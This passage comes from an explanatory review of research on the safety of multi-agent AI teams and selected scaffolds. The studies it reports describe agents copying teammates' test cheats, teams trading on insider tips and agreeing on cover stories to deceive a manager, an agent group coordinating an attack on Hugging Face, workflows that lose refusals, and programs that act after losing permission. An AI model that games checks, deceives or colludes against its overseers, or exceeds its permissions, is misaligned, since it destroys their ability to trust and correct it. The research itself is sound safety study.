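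Shen and colleagues tested whether the lower ethics scores had simpler explanations. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got high ethics scores. Excluding refusals reduced the single agents' lead in the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the graders' original scale from 1 to 7, so refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap. The researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how much raters would agree.

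How the team was arranged mattered little. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and email contacts. Hierarchical teams did slightly worse on both scores. The share of agents told to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. But all 90 teams still divided the work, so changing the message routes this way didn't remove the suspected cause.

### How much a newer model helped

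The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent. To measure the change, Shen and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × team × newer

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between teams and single agents is then β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. If the newer model made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, β₃ would be zero.

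Each gap in the table is the team's score minus the single agent's. In the second software project, a program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the ethics score depended on how many cases it missed.

| | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
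| **Sepsis treatment** | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| **News recommendation** | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy, the newer model raised the ethics score of single agents by 0.066 and that of teams by about 0.50, so a test of single agents would have missed most of the improvement. In news recommendation, single agents and teams both improved by 0.213, so the gap between them did not change. A few Opus 4.5 teams in the consultancy still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores.

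Teams also lost their business advantage wherever the ethics gap closed. This suggests that they had scored well on business largely by proposing things a single agent would have rejected.

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but the researchers found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, and teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails.

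### Cheating after a teammate's success

In the consultancy experiments, teams divided up a task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) instead studied agents that each had a complete task but could read their teammates' work. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for specific test inputs or tamper with the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the wrong answer.

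Most experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of four or 16, agents shared a record of the code each had submitted in the previous round and whether the automated check had accepted it. 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Agents that see a cheat may also be working on a problem that invites cheating, so Vaid ran further experiments with prepared records to isolate the effect of seeing a cheat. When the record included one accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%, gpt-4.1 did so 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

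In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. This difference came from an extra sentence in the team instructions rather than from working in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave it to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

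An agent that sees the cheat might copy it because the accepted label acts as permission, or because the code shows how to pass an otherwise impossible test. There is evidence for both. Changing only the label had a large effect, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labeled as rejected, which suggests that they found the working method useful whatever the label.

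When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it presented the same code as a teammate's. A developer can therefore test for this weakness without running a team, by giving a single agent a realistic record to read, though a test with an empty record would miss it.

### Rejections and warnings

Catching a cheat doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still see the rejected code in the record, and 59 of the 172 cheated. In another, cheating fell from 96% to 68% after a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record altogether would help.

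Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it labeled the cheat as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

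Where the warning appeared also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, barely reduced the number of agents cheating, from 81 to 78 of 84. An honest warning in the chat reduced the number from 54 to 18 of 84, although that experiment used a record without labels.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

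Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads through a network that allows it can depend heavily on the task.

### A habit stored outside the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stayed the same throughout these experiments. What an agent does depends on its weights and on the text it receives. A shared record can therefore preserve a behavior even if every agent starts fresh:

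1. One agent cheats, and the automated check accepts its code.
2. The program adds the code and the label to the record.
3. In the next round, the other agents read the record before submitting their own code.
4. Most of them cheat too, which adds more accepted cheats to the record.

No agent has to remember the previous round. Replacing all the members with new copies of the same model wouldn't help, because the copies would read the same record.

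Through this process, an added sentence that makes cheating somewhat more common at first can lead to a team in which nearly everyone cheats. If 7% of agents cheat in the first round, independently of one another, a team of four has a 25% chance of having at least one cheat in the record after that round. If 33% cheat, as they did with the extra sentence about acceptance, the chance is 80%. The real chances are probably lower, because agents on a team work on the same problem and so aren't fully independent.

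Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the effect passed through the notes.

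### Insider trading by one agent and by three

The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated separately, even when they learned from each other. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that made one decision together and then had to explain it. The setting was a simulated investment firm in which a colleague passes on confidential news of a coming merger. Public information favors keeping the firm's current holdings, but buying shares before the announcement would bring a large profit.

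In one condition, a single agent handled everything. In the other, an information agent gathered public and private signals, a strategy agent made a recommendation, and a decision agent chose whether to trade and reported to the manager. After a trade with a misleading report, the manager asked the agents directly whether they had known about the merger.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times with a single agent and 100 times with a team, for 14,000 runs of each type.

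| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| **Traded on the confidential information** | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| **Misled the manager in the report, out of runs with such a trade** | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| **Kept up the deception when asked, out of runs with a misleading report** | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| **All three, out of all runs** | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. Teams deceived the manager twice as often overall, mainly because they traded more often. If teams had lied after a trade at the same rate as single agents, their overall deception rate would still have been about 60%.

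The higher trading rate could in principle come from individual tendencies alone, since three agents have more chances than one to favor the trade. The table below shows whether this explains the rate in the highest-pressure condition, where missing a profit target could lead to layoffs and the deletion of the agents. The middle column gives how often at least one of three independent agents would trade, calculated with the earlier formula.

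| Instructions | Single agent | At least one of three independent agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act ethically and lawfully** | 10% | 27% | 91% |
| **Manage the portfolio** | 32% | 69% | 97% |
| **Maximize profit** | 46% | 84% | 98% |
| **Maximize profit by any means** | 77% | 99% | 96% |

Individual tendencies could explain the team's rate under the most permissive instructions, but not under instructions to act ethically, where the team's 91% is more than three times the calculated figure. The calculation also overestimates the rate that individual tendencies would produce, because only the decision agent could make the final trade.

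The researchers varied the message routes in only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the routes made little difference. Under the same pressure, the single agent kept up a deception in 24% of runs, compared with 85% for the team when each agent passed its work to the next and 78% when all three shared a discussion. The size of the effect varied between models. The overall trading rate rose from 27.2% to 78.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 48.3% to 56.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

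Some teams agreed on a cover story. In one run with Gemma-3-27B, the agents discussed the manager's question privately and decided to deny any knowledge of the merger. Two of them then sent the manager similar denials. So if team members could talk to each other first, matching answers from several of them are weak evidence that the team is telling the truth.

Training individual agents can also make a team more honest. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. The rate of persistent deception fell from 62% to 30% in teams and from 31% to 16% in single agents. They then had each model write its own answers and adjusted its word choices toward those that a small, honesty-trained model would make, which reduced the rates further, to 15% and 6%. Teams remained more deceptive than single agents after each step.

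### Agents that formed a group on their own

In all three studies, the researchers decided who could communicate with whom. But in July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

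*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated through the board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

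In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson offers two interpretations of the group's behavior. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may be best understood as a single agent with worse aims than its members. But Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The members would then have been unusually prone to misbehave from the start, and part of the group's behavior would be the sum of their individual tendencies. Comparing similar agents with and without access to the board would help separate these explanations.

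### Prompts, tasks and weaker models

These effects could come from the prompts rather than from teamwork. Vaid's sentence about acceptance shows how easily this can happen. The insider-trading study has a similar weakness, because the information agent's role included passing on private signals, so sharing the confidential tip was part of its job. Shen and colleagues controlled for role-playing by giving the single agent a list of the team's roles and asking it to simulate a discussion among them. The gap remained, so merely mentioning roles doesn't explain it.

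The objection matters less for a developer who selects teams, because prompts and role descriptions are part of the scaffold. If a sentence in a prompt makes a team cheat, selection can copy that sentence along with the rest of the scaffold. The objection still matters for choosing a remedy, because rebuilding a team's message routes would be a mistake if deleting one line would solve the problem.

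The tasks also made misbehavior more likely. No honest program could pass Vaid's faulty test, and Shen and colleagues designed their tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict. Researchers can use the results to compare single agents with teams, but not to estimate how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. Teams may also find more harmful solutions just because they try more approaches. In the sepsis task, for example, they explored a wider range of methods than single agents did, even though the single agents had extra iterations.

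The evidence on whether better models avoid these problems is mixed. The insider-trading study used only open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the best models of 2026. Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues measured, and Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every cheat it saw. But the gap in news recommendation didn't shrink with the newer model, and seeing a cheat affected every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, including several from 2026. A model that resists in one setting may give in elsewhere. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

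### What selection could act on

Selection needs variation, differences in fitness and inheritance, and the 90 sampled consultancies show the first two. Teams in which more agents were told to ignore ethics scored lower on ethics but higher on business, so a developer who ranked teams by business results would tend to favor the less ethical ones. Shen and colleagues didn't test inheritance, since they didn't copy the winners or run another round.

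Whether copies of a team inherit the behavior depends on its cause. If it comes from one member's tendency, it is copied with that member's model and instructions. If it comes from how the work is divided, it is copied with the scaffold, which determines who sees which part of the task. If a shared record triggers it, it may reappear only when the record is copied too, but starting with an empty record does not guarantee that it will stay away. If the scaffold still contained Vaid's sentence about acceptance, about a third of the agents might cheat in the first round and fill the new record with cheats again.

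## What repeated selection on team results does to safety

When a developer repeatedly keeps the teams with the best results, the teams' safety can change from round to round even if the developer never measures it. This happens only if a behavior that affects safety is correlated with the score, so that surviving teams show more or less of it than discarded ones, and copies of the surviving teams inherit it. Both conditions follow from the Price equation, in which selection changes a trait only through its covariance with fitness.

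### Three harmful habits

Suppose the average coding team repairs 20 bugs and the five survivors average 28. If a habit rises or falls steadily with the score, its expected change after one round is:

change in habit = inheritance × slope × (survivors' average score − population's average score)

The slope is how much the habit differs between teams whose scores are one bug apart. Inheritance is the fraction of the survivors' difference that remains in their copies, here 0.75. The table applies the formula to three invented harmful habits.

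| | Slope, in percentage points per bug | Teams' average before selection | Expected average after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skipping slow tests** | +3 | 40% of jobs | 58% of jobs |
| **Deleting unfamiliar files** | −2 | 20% of jobs | 8% of jobs |
| **Writing passwords to a log** | 0 | 50% of jobs | 50% of jobs |

When teams are repeatedly selected on their results, skipping slow tests spreads because it saves time. Deleting unfamiliar files breaks repairs, so selection removes most of this behavior without anyone looking for it. Selecting whole cages of hens for eggs and survival reduced pecking in much the same way.

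The hidden tests don't check the log, so writing passwords there doesn't affect the score. The share of teams with this habit stays the same on average, but in a single run it can change a lot by chance. If 10 of the 20 teams always do it and the other 10 never do, there is a 30% chance that the five survivors will include at most one team with the habit or at least four. After enough rounds, chance alone will lead to either every team having the habit or none having it, unless new edits change this.

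Selecting teams by bug count does little to remove rare harms, just as it does little to remove harms unrelated to that count. A habit that destroys a database once in 10,000 jobs has only a 0.5% chance of showing up in fifty bug reports.

The relation between safety and score can differ even between simple games. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a single agent running on Claude Sonnet revised its own strategy after each round, guided only by its reward. In one game, its reward rose from 1 to 44, and a separate measure that accounts for safety rose from −4 to 44. In another, the safety measure fell from the best possible value to the worst in two rounds. The reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so selecting the higher-scoring version, instead of always adopting the revision, would have kept the safe original.

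### How AgentBreeder evolves scaffolds

AgentBreeder, the system in which Rosser and Foerster evolved scaffolds, provides the most direct test of what selecting whole teams does to safety. The search starts from seven hand-designed scaffolds, including a debate between agents and a scheme that assigns expert roles. Each generation then has four steps:

1. The program scores every new scaffold on a capability test and, depending on the objective, on a safety test.
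2. It converts each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers and uses these to sort the whole population into clusters of similar designs.
3. It picks out the best scaffolds in each cluster. If there are two objectives, these are the scaffolds on the *Pareto front*, which can't be beaten on one objective without a loss on the other.
4. It draws one or two of these scaffolds at random, and a language model alters the one or combines the two. The program repeats this until it has ten new scaffolds.

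Choosing parents from every cluster preserves different designs even if one cluster outscores the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new scaffolds, and the agents inside them ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Both models date from 2024.

The safety test consisted of harmful requests reworded to get around a model's refusals. A language model judged the responses against principles from Claude's constitution. Rosser and Foerster ran separate searches on three capability tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge and graduate-level science.

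### Selecting for capability alone

The first set of searches selected scaffolds on capability alone. For each capability test, the table compares the best starting scaffold with the one found after 20 generations. All scores are out of 100, and the safety scores have a margin of error of about four points.

| | Reading comprehension | General knowledge | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
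| **Capability before** | 70.4 | 82.6 | 39.4 |
| **Capability after** | 72.3 | 82.4 | 41.2 |
| **Safety before** | 31.2 | 17.8 | 55.6 |
| **Safety after** | 39.4 | 58.0 | 43.8 |

Rosser and Foerster conclude that leaving safety out of the objective creates no strong push toward safe or unsafe behavior. The safety scores changed by +8, +40 and −12 points, with no consistent direction. Each test used only one search, so the differences may reflect which scaffold happened to win. Rosser and Foerster also tested three scaffolds that an earlier program, ADAS, had found by searching for capability alone. These scored between 57.0 and 76.4 on safety, above all three starting scaffolds in the table.

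### Adding safety to the score, or harm

The second set of searches rewarded both capability and safety. This raised the safety score by an average of 79.4% over the best starting scaffold, but the results varied widely.

| | Reading comprehension | General knowledge | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety, compared with 40.8 for the safest starting scaffold** | 86.0 | 84.4 | 49.2 |
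| **Increase in safety** | 111% | 107% | 21% |
| **Capability** | 62.0 | 84.0 | 36.8 |
| **Capability of the best starting scaffold** | 78.0 | 81.6 | 32.4 |
| **Helpfulness, compared with 85.2 to 87.2 for the starting scaffolds** | 83.6 | 76.0 | 86.8 |

In reading comprehension, the safest scaffold scored 16 points lower on capability than the best starting scaffold. In general knowledge, the safest scaffold was less helpful. The science search also produced a scaffold that gained safety points by refusing, scoring 95.2 for safety but only 49.6 for helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster excluded it from the comparison after the search. The search did not score helpfulness, so it would have kept using that scaffold to generate new ones.

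It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from selection. When safety counted toward the score, the program could make seven kinds of edit that were unavailable in the capability-only searches, such as adding an agent for ethical oversight or returning a default answer when something harmful is detected. The two sets of searches therefore differed in the available edits as well as in the score, and a fair comparison would offer the same edits in both.

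In a final search, the program rewarded both harmful responses and capability. Nobody told the model that wrote the scaffolds to make them unsafe. After ten generations, the least safe scaffold was slightly less safe than any of the starting ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Its capability was ordinary, so a capability test alone would not have revealed the problem. The rest of the data counts against Rosser and Foerster's suggestion that scaffolds may weaken a model's defenses more easily than they strengthen them. Rewarding safety moved the safety score much further than rewarding harm did, and the most capable scaffold from the search that rewarded harm was safer than every starting scaffold.

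*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares the same six models answering directly and through three scaffolds, cites the 79.4% figure as evidence that scaffold design strongly affects safety. AgentBreeder's starting scaffolds also support this, since they all used the same model but had safety scores ranging from 18.0 to 40.8. Selection therefore had differences to act on. But AgentBreeder's experiment was small, with at most 20 generations of ten new scaffolds each, and it tested only whether a team answers harmful requests. It didn't test the kind of harm that the unselected consultancy teams caused when they divided up an ordinary business task.

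### A coding workflow that stopped refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, also studied a search over whole workflows but got a very different result. They used AFlow, a program that rewrites a workflow's code, runs each new version and uses the results to decide which versions to develop further. The starting workflow was a single step in which the model Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. AFlow improved this workflow over 20 iterations on ordinary programming problems, and the researchers took the version with the best test results.

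They then gave the original and the final workflow 160 requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nothing in the final workflow looked dangerous. The model wrote three independent answers, and another step chose among them and tended to prefer the most detailed one. That step could therefore choose working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

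This structure could remove refusals. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always chose code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6%. But the same model tends to respond to the same request in the same way, especially at the low randomness setting that the researchers used. The three attempts therefore probably had a smaller effect, and other parts of the workflow may have contributed.

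Choosing among several attempts gives a programming workflow more chances to find a correct solution. If the search selected the structure for that reason, the loss of refusals was a side effect of a trait that raised the score. Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%. The study covered one search with one model, so it can't show how often such searches end this way.

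### Single agents that learn from their successes

Most other evidence comes from single agents that store experience or rewrite their own instructions. These agents have no rival teams, and the process selects, if anything, updates that seem useful. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent summarized strategies from its software repairs over three rounds. With these strategies in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of malicious requests, down from 99.4%. When the researchers told it to treat the strategies only as a reference, it refused 66.9%.

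In the same study, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely until around round 60 of 100. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then started using refunds to get good ratings. The habit was harmful but raised the agent's score, like a tester's habit of skipping slow tests. The change came suddenly, whereas models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually.

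Stored experience can make agents less safe even when it contains nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents saved experience only from harmless household and web tasks. Early on, they became more likely to carry out harmful requests, and none returned to its original level of safety.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-updating personal assistants with versions that couldn't update themselves, using more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. On the same 3,435 candidate tasks, the self-updating agents had safety failures in 1,105 (32%) and the others in 833 (24%). In one case, an agent wrote itself a tool that hid private details only if asked. The researchers used a program that rewrote tasks to bring out failures in the self-updating agents, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such agents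 fail in ordinary use.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, suggest one way such losses could arise, without assuming that usefulness and safety are opposed. An update that helped with one task may carry over to tasks where its safety assumptions don't hold. If the process also discards correct refusals and near misses, later versions would have little evidence of when to stop.

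### Bidders that learn to deceive

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied agents that gain directly from misleading others. Two agents competed for a client's contract in 50 business scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, and the client saw only what the agents said. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed both agents' statements and rewrote its own instructions. An auditor with access to the profiles then counted deceptive claims.

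Across six models whose instructions didn't mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10% before the revision to 20–48% after it. The share of an agent's turns that contained deceptive claims rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. However, the agents had already deceived the client in 84–94% of sessions before the revision, so it mostly increased deception that was already common.

The researchers also asked some agents to revise their instructions toward honesty and others toward deception. Strategies aimed at deception carried over better to nine new scenarios. Two models won every contract with them, and one of these models won only 67% with strategies aimed at honesty. But the experiment didn't really compare deception with honesty. For two models, the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session after a revision toward honesty, compared with fewer than four after a revision with no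 guidance.

Ying and colleagues' experiment shows that competition can reward deception when the client has no way to check bidders' claims. They also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that no rare alternative can displace it once most of the population uses it. The experiment can't establish this because each agent made only one revision, and there was no population, no copying of winners and no attempt to introduce honest bidders among deceptive ones.

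### Why unsafe versions survive

A trait that is harmless when it spreads can become dangerous later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit single-agent programs to make them cheaper to run. The original program checked permission before every protected action. One cheaper version passed every test, but it stored the answer and checked again only when the access token's version number changed.

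The researchers then added permissions that someone else could revoke while that number stayed the same. The program that stored answers kept acting after it lost permission. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, while all the original programs still worked correctly. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

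In another experiment, the search could choose from an archive of earlier programs. In 22 of 48 runs, it kept an unsafe program because of the score that program had earned before the rules changed, although the archive also contained a correct one. When the researchers recalculated the scores under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with correct programs. Separate tests still found unsafe behavior in three of them, compared with 25 when the search relied on the old scores.

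AgentBreeder also scores each scaffold only once. If the environment changed, an outdated score could keep an unsafe scaffold among the parents for many generations, and its copies would inherit the fault.

Finding a failure doesn't always remove it either. In 14 of 84 cases that began with a failed program, both proposed replacements also failed, so a rule that keeps the current program when no replacement passes left the unsafe one running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14. Where the researchers checked all programs fully, the final versions were correct and still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the checks. Selecting for efficiency therefore didn't require sacrificing safety in these tasks.

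### The argument from selection pressure

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents an early, broad case that selection makes AI systems less safe. It argues that developers who choose systems for their competitiveness are in effect carrying out natural selection, which favors selfish traits even if nobody wants them.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make a more conditional argument. Training shapes AI systems, but so do the decisions of developers, users and regulators about which systems to copy, replace or ban. Traits such as aggression and deception could spread if these decisions depend on how a system performs relative to others, so that it gains from their losses, or if agents compete for a limited resource. Competition alone isn't enough, because agents that never change or get replaced can compete without evolving.

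In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations and could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80% to 90% among Claude agents, started at around 70% and declined among GPT-4 agents, and often fell below 60% among Gemini agents. The same selection process had different effects depending on the model.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that safety imposes burdens, which evolution tends to eliminate. They list "deceptive evolution" among the effects that make self-evolving agents dangerous. But safety rose in two of AgentBreeder's three capability-only searches, which suggests that selection doesn't always make teams less safe.

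### Why AgentBreeder found no consistent loss

The simplest explanation is that being safe did not lower the scores of AgentBreeder's scaffolds. The capability tests contained no harmful requests, so a team that refused such requests could score as high as one that answered them. If so, selection did not push safety in either direction, as with the password log. It did push the bidders toward dishonesty, because a false claim could win them the contract.

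AgentBreeder's scaffolds also had no way to gain from each other's losses. They competed for places among the parents, but each was tested separately, so none could mislead a rival. The argument by Hammond and colleagues doesn't predict a loss of safety under these conditions, but the broader claim by Lin and colleagues does, unless it applies only where safety lowers the score.

Selection was also weak. Capability rose by an average of only 1.2 points over the best starting scaffolds. Even if each one-point gain in capability had lowered safety by two points, the expected safety loss would have been 2.3 points, less than the margin of error. The null result therefore can't rule out a moderate conflict between capability and safety.

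The AFlow result shows that safety can also fall when refusing doesn't lower the capability test score. In that case, the workflow's structure affected both programming and refusals. AgentBreeder's searches could have produced such a structure too, but there have been too few searches of either kind to know how common it is.

A better test would use tasks where safety and success conflict, such as the business plans of the unselected consultancies. Researchers could select teams on business results for many rounds and measure their ethics scores without using them for selection. They would also need comparison lineages with the same edits but randomly chosen parents. If ethics scores fell only in the selected lineages, selection would be responsible, whereas an equal fall in both would more likely come from the edits. Chen and colleagues propose a related test for evolving agents, with ordinary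 tasks, no attacker and a fixed set of safety questions that researchers repeat as the agent changes. Both tests would need several independent runs, since a single lineage can lose a safe habit by chance.

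## Assigning credit when only the team is scored

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each member contributed to a joint result. A single team score doesn't show this. If a writer, a tester and a coordinator produce software that scores 90, the writer might have scored 90 alone, or the team might have scored nothing without the tester. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to see how other groupings of the same members perform.

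Team selection avoids the problem of assigning credit because it copies the members together. Copies of a team that scored 90 contain the same writer, tester and coordinator, so they tend to do well whichever member deserves the credit. The developer needs to know what each member contributed only when changing part of a team, such as replacing its weakest member.

The drawback is that weak members survive in good teams. Suppose ten members contribute independently to a team's score, and contributions in every role follow a normal distribution with the same variance. On average, 2.5 members of a random team come from the worst quarter for their role. If the developer keeps the top quarter of teams, each surviving team still has about 1.3 such members on average. The same effect made team selection inefficient among the foraging robots. The score also doesn't show which members are weak, so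 if a surviving team makes a dangerous mistake, the developer doesn't know which agent to correct.

### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

Suppose the developer tests every possible group of the three members:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| **Writer alone** | 40 |
| **Writer and tester** | 70 |
| **Writer and coordinator** | 50 |
| **All three** | 90 |
| **Any group without the writer** | 0 |

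A member's *leave-one-out credit* is the full team's score minus the score without that member. The writer gets 90 − 0 = 90, the tester 90 − 50 = 40, and the coordinator 90 − 70 = 20. These credits add up to 150, although the team scored only 90. The tester's 40 points depend on having a writer, so they count toward both members' credit.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the score among the members without counting anything twice. If the members join the team one at a time, each can be credited with how much the score rises when it joins. That credit depends on which members joined earlier, so a member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

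| Order of joining | Writer | Tester | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer, tester, coordinator** | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| **Writer, coordinator, tester** | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| **Tester, writer, coordinator** | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| **Tester, coordinator, writer** | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coordinator, writer, tester** | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| **Coordinator, tester, writer** | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 63.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |

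The three values add up to 90. The general formula for member i of a team of n is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v is a group's score. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The tester adds 30 points when only the writer has already joined, which happens in 1/6 of the orders, and 40 points when both the writer and the coordinator have, which happens in 1/3 of them. This gives 30 × 1/6 + 40 × 1/3 = 5 + 13.3 = 18.3.

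*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make the Shapley value attractive: members who contribute equally get equal credit, members who contribute nothing get none, and the credits add up to the total. But a member's fair share isn't always the number a developer needs. The tester's share is 18.3, but removing the tester would lower the team's score by 40 points.

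The Shapley value also takes many runs to compute. A team of ten has 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, so testing each group on fifty bug reports takes about 51,000 runs. Leave-one-out credit takes only 550, because it tests just the full team and the ten teams with one member removed. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out credit with methods that test many groups, using hand-designed teams of four to six agents. Leave-one-out credit identified the most important agents about as well, with between a twelfth and a half of the computing resources.

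### Redundant members and matched pairs

Leave-one-out credit can fail badly when members duplicate each other. Suppose a writer works with two checkers that catch the same errors. The team scores 80 with one or both checkers and 20 with neither. Removing either checker alone doesn't change the score, so each gets zero credit. If a developer dropped both for that reason, the team would lose 60 points. The Shapley value gives each checker 10 points and the writer 60. From these values, the developer could tell that the checkers matter, but not that one would be enough.

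The opposite problem arises when members have adapted to each other. In a team that a developer has copied intact for many rounds, the tester might report errors in a shorthand that only its own coder understands. Suppose this pair scores 80, the team scores 30 if the developer replaces either one, and an entirely new pair scores 70. If the developer measures each member's contribution by replacing that member alone, the coder and the tester each seem to be worth 50 points, although replacing both would lower the score by only 10. The Shapley value, with the new pair as the baseline, gives each of them 5 points. These add up to the correct total, but they don't show that replacing just one member would lower the score by 50.

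In both cases the problem is the same: the value lies in a combination, and the method has to assign it to individuals.

### What counts as removing an agent

A team often can't run at all without the agent that hands out the work. If the developer scores the team as zero when that agent is removed, the agent gets a lot of credit simply for keeping the system running. Lu and colleagues therefore compared removing an agent with other changes, such as running it on a weaker model or giving it an improved prompt.

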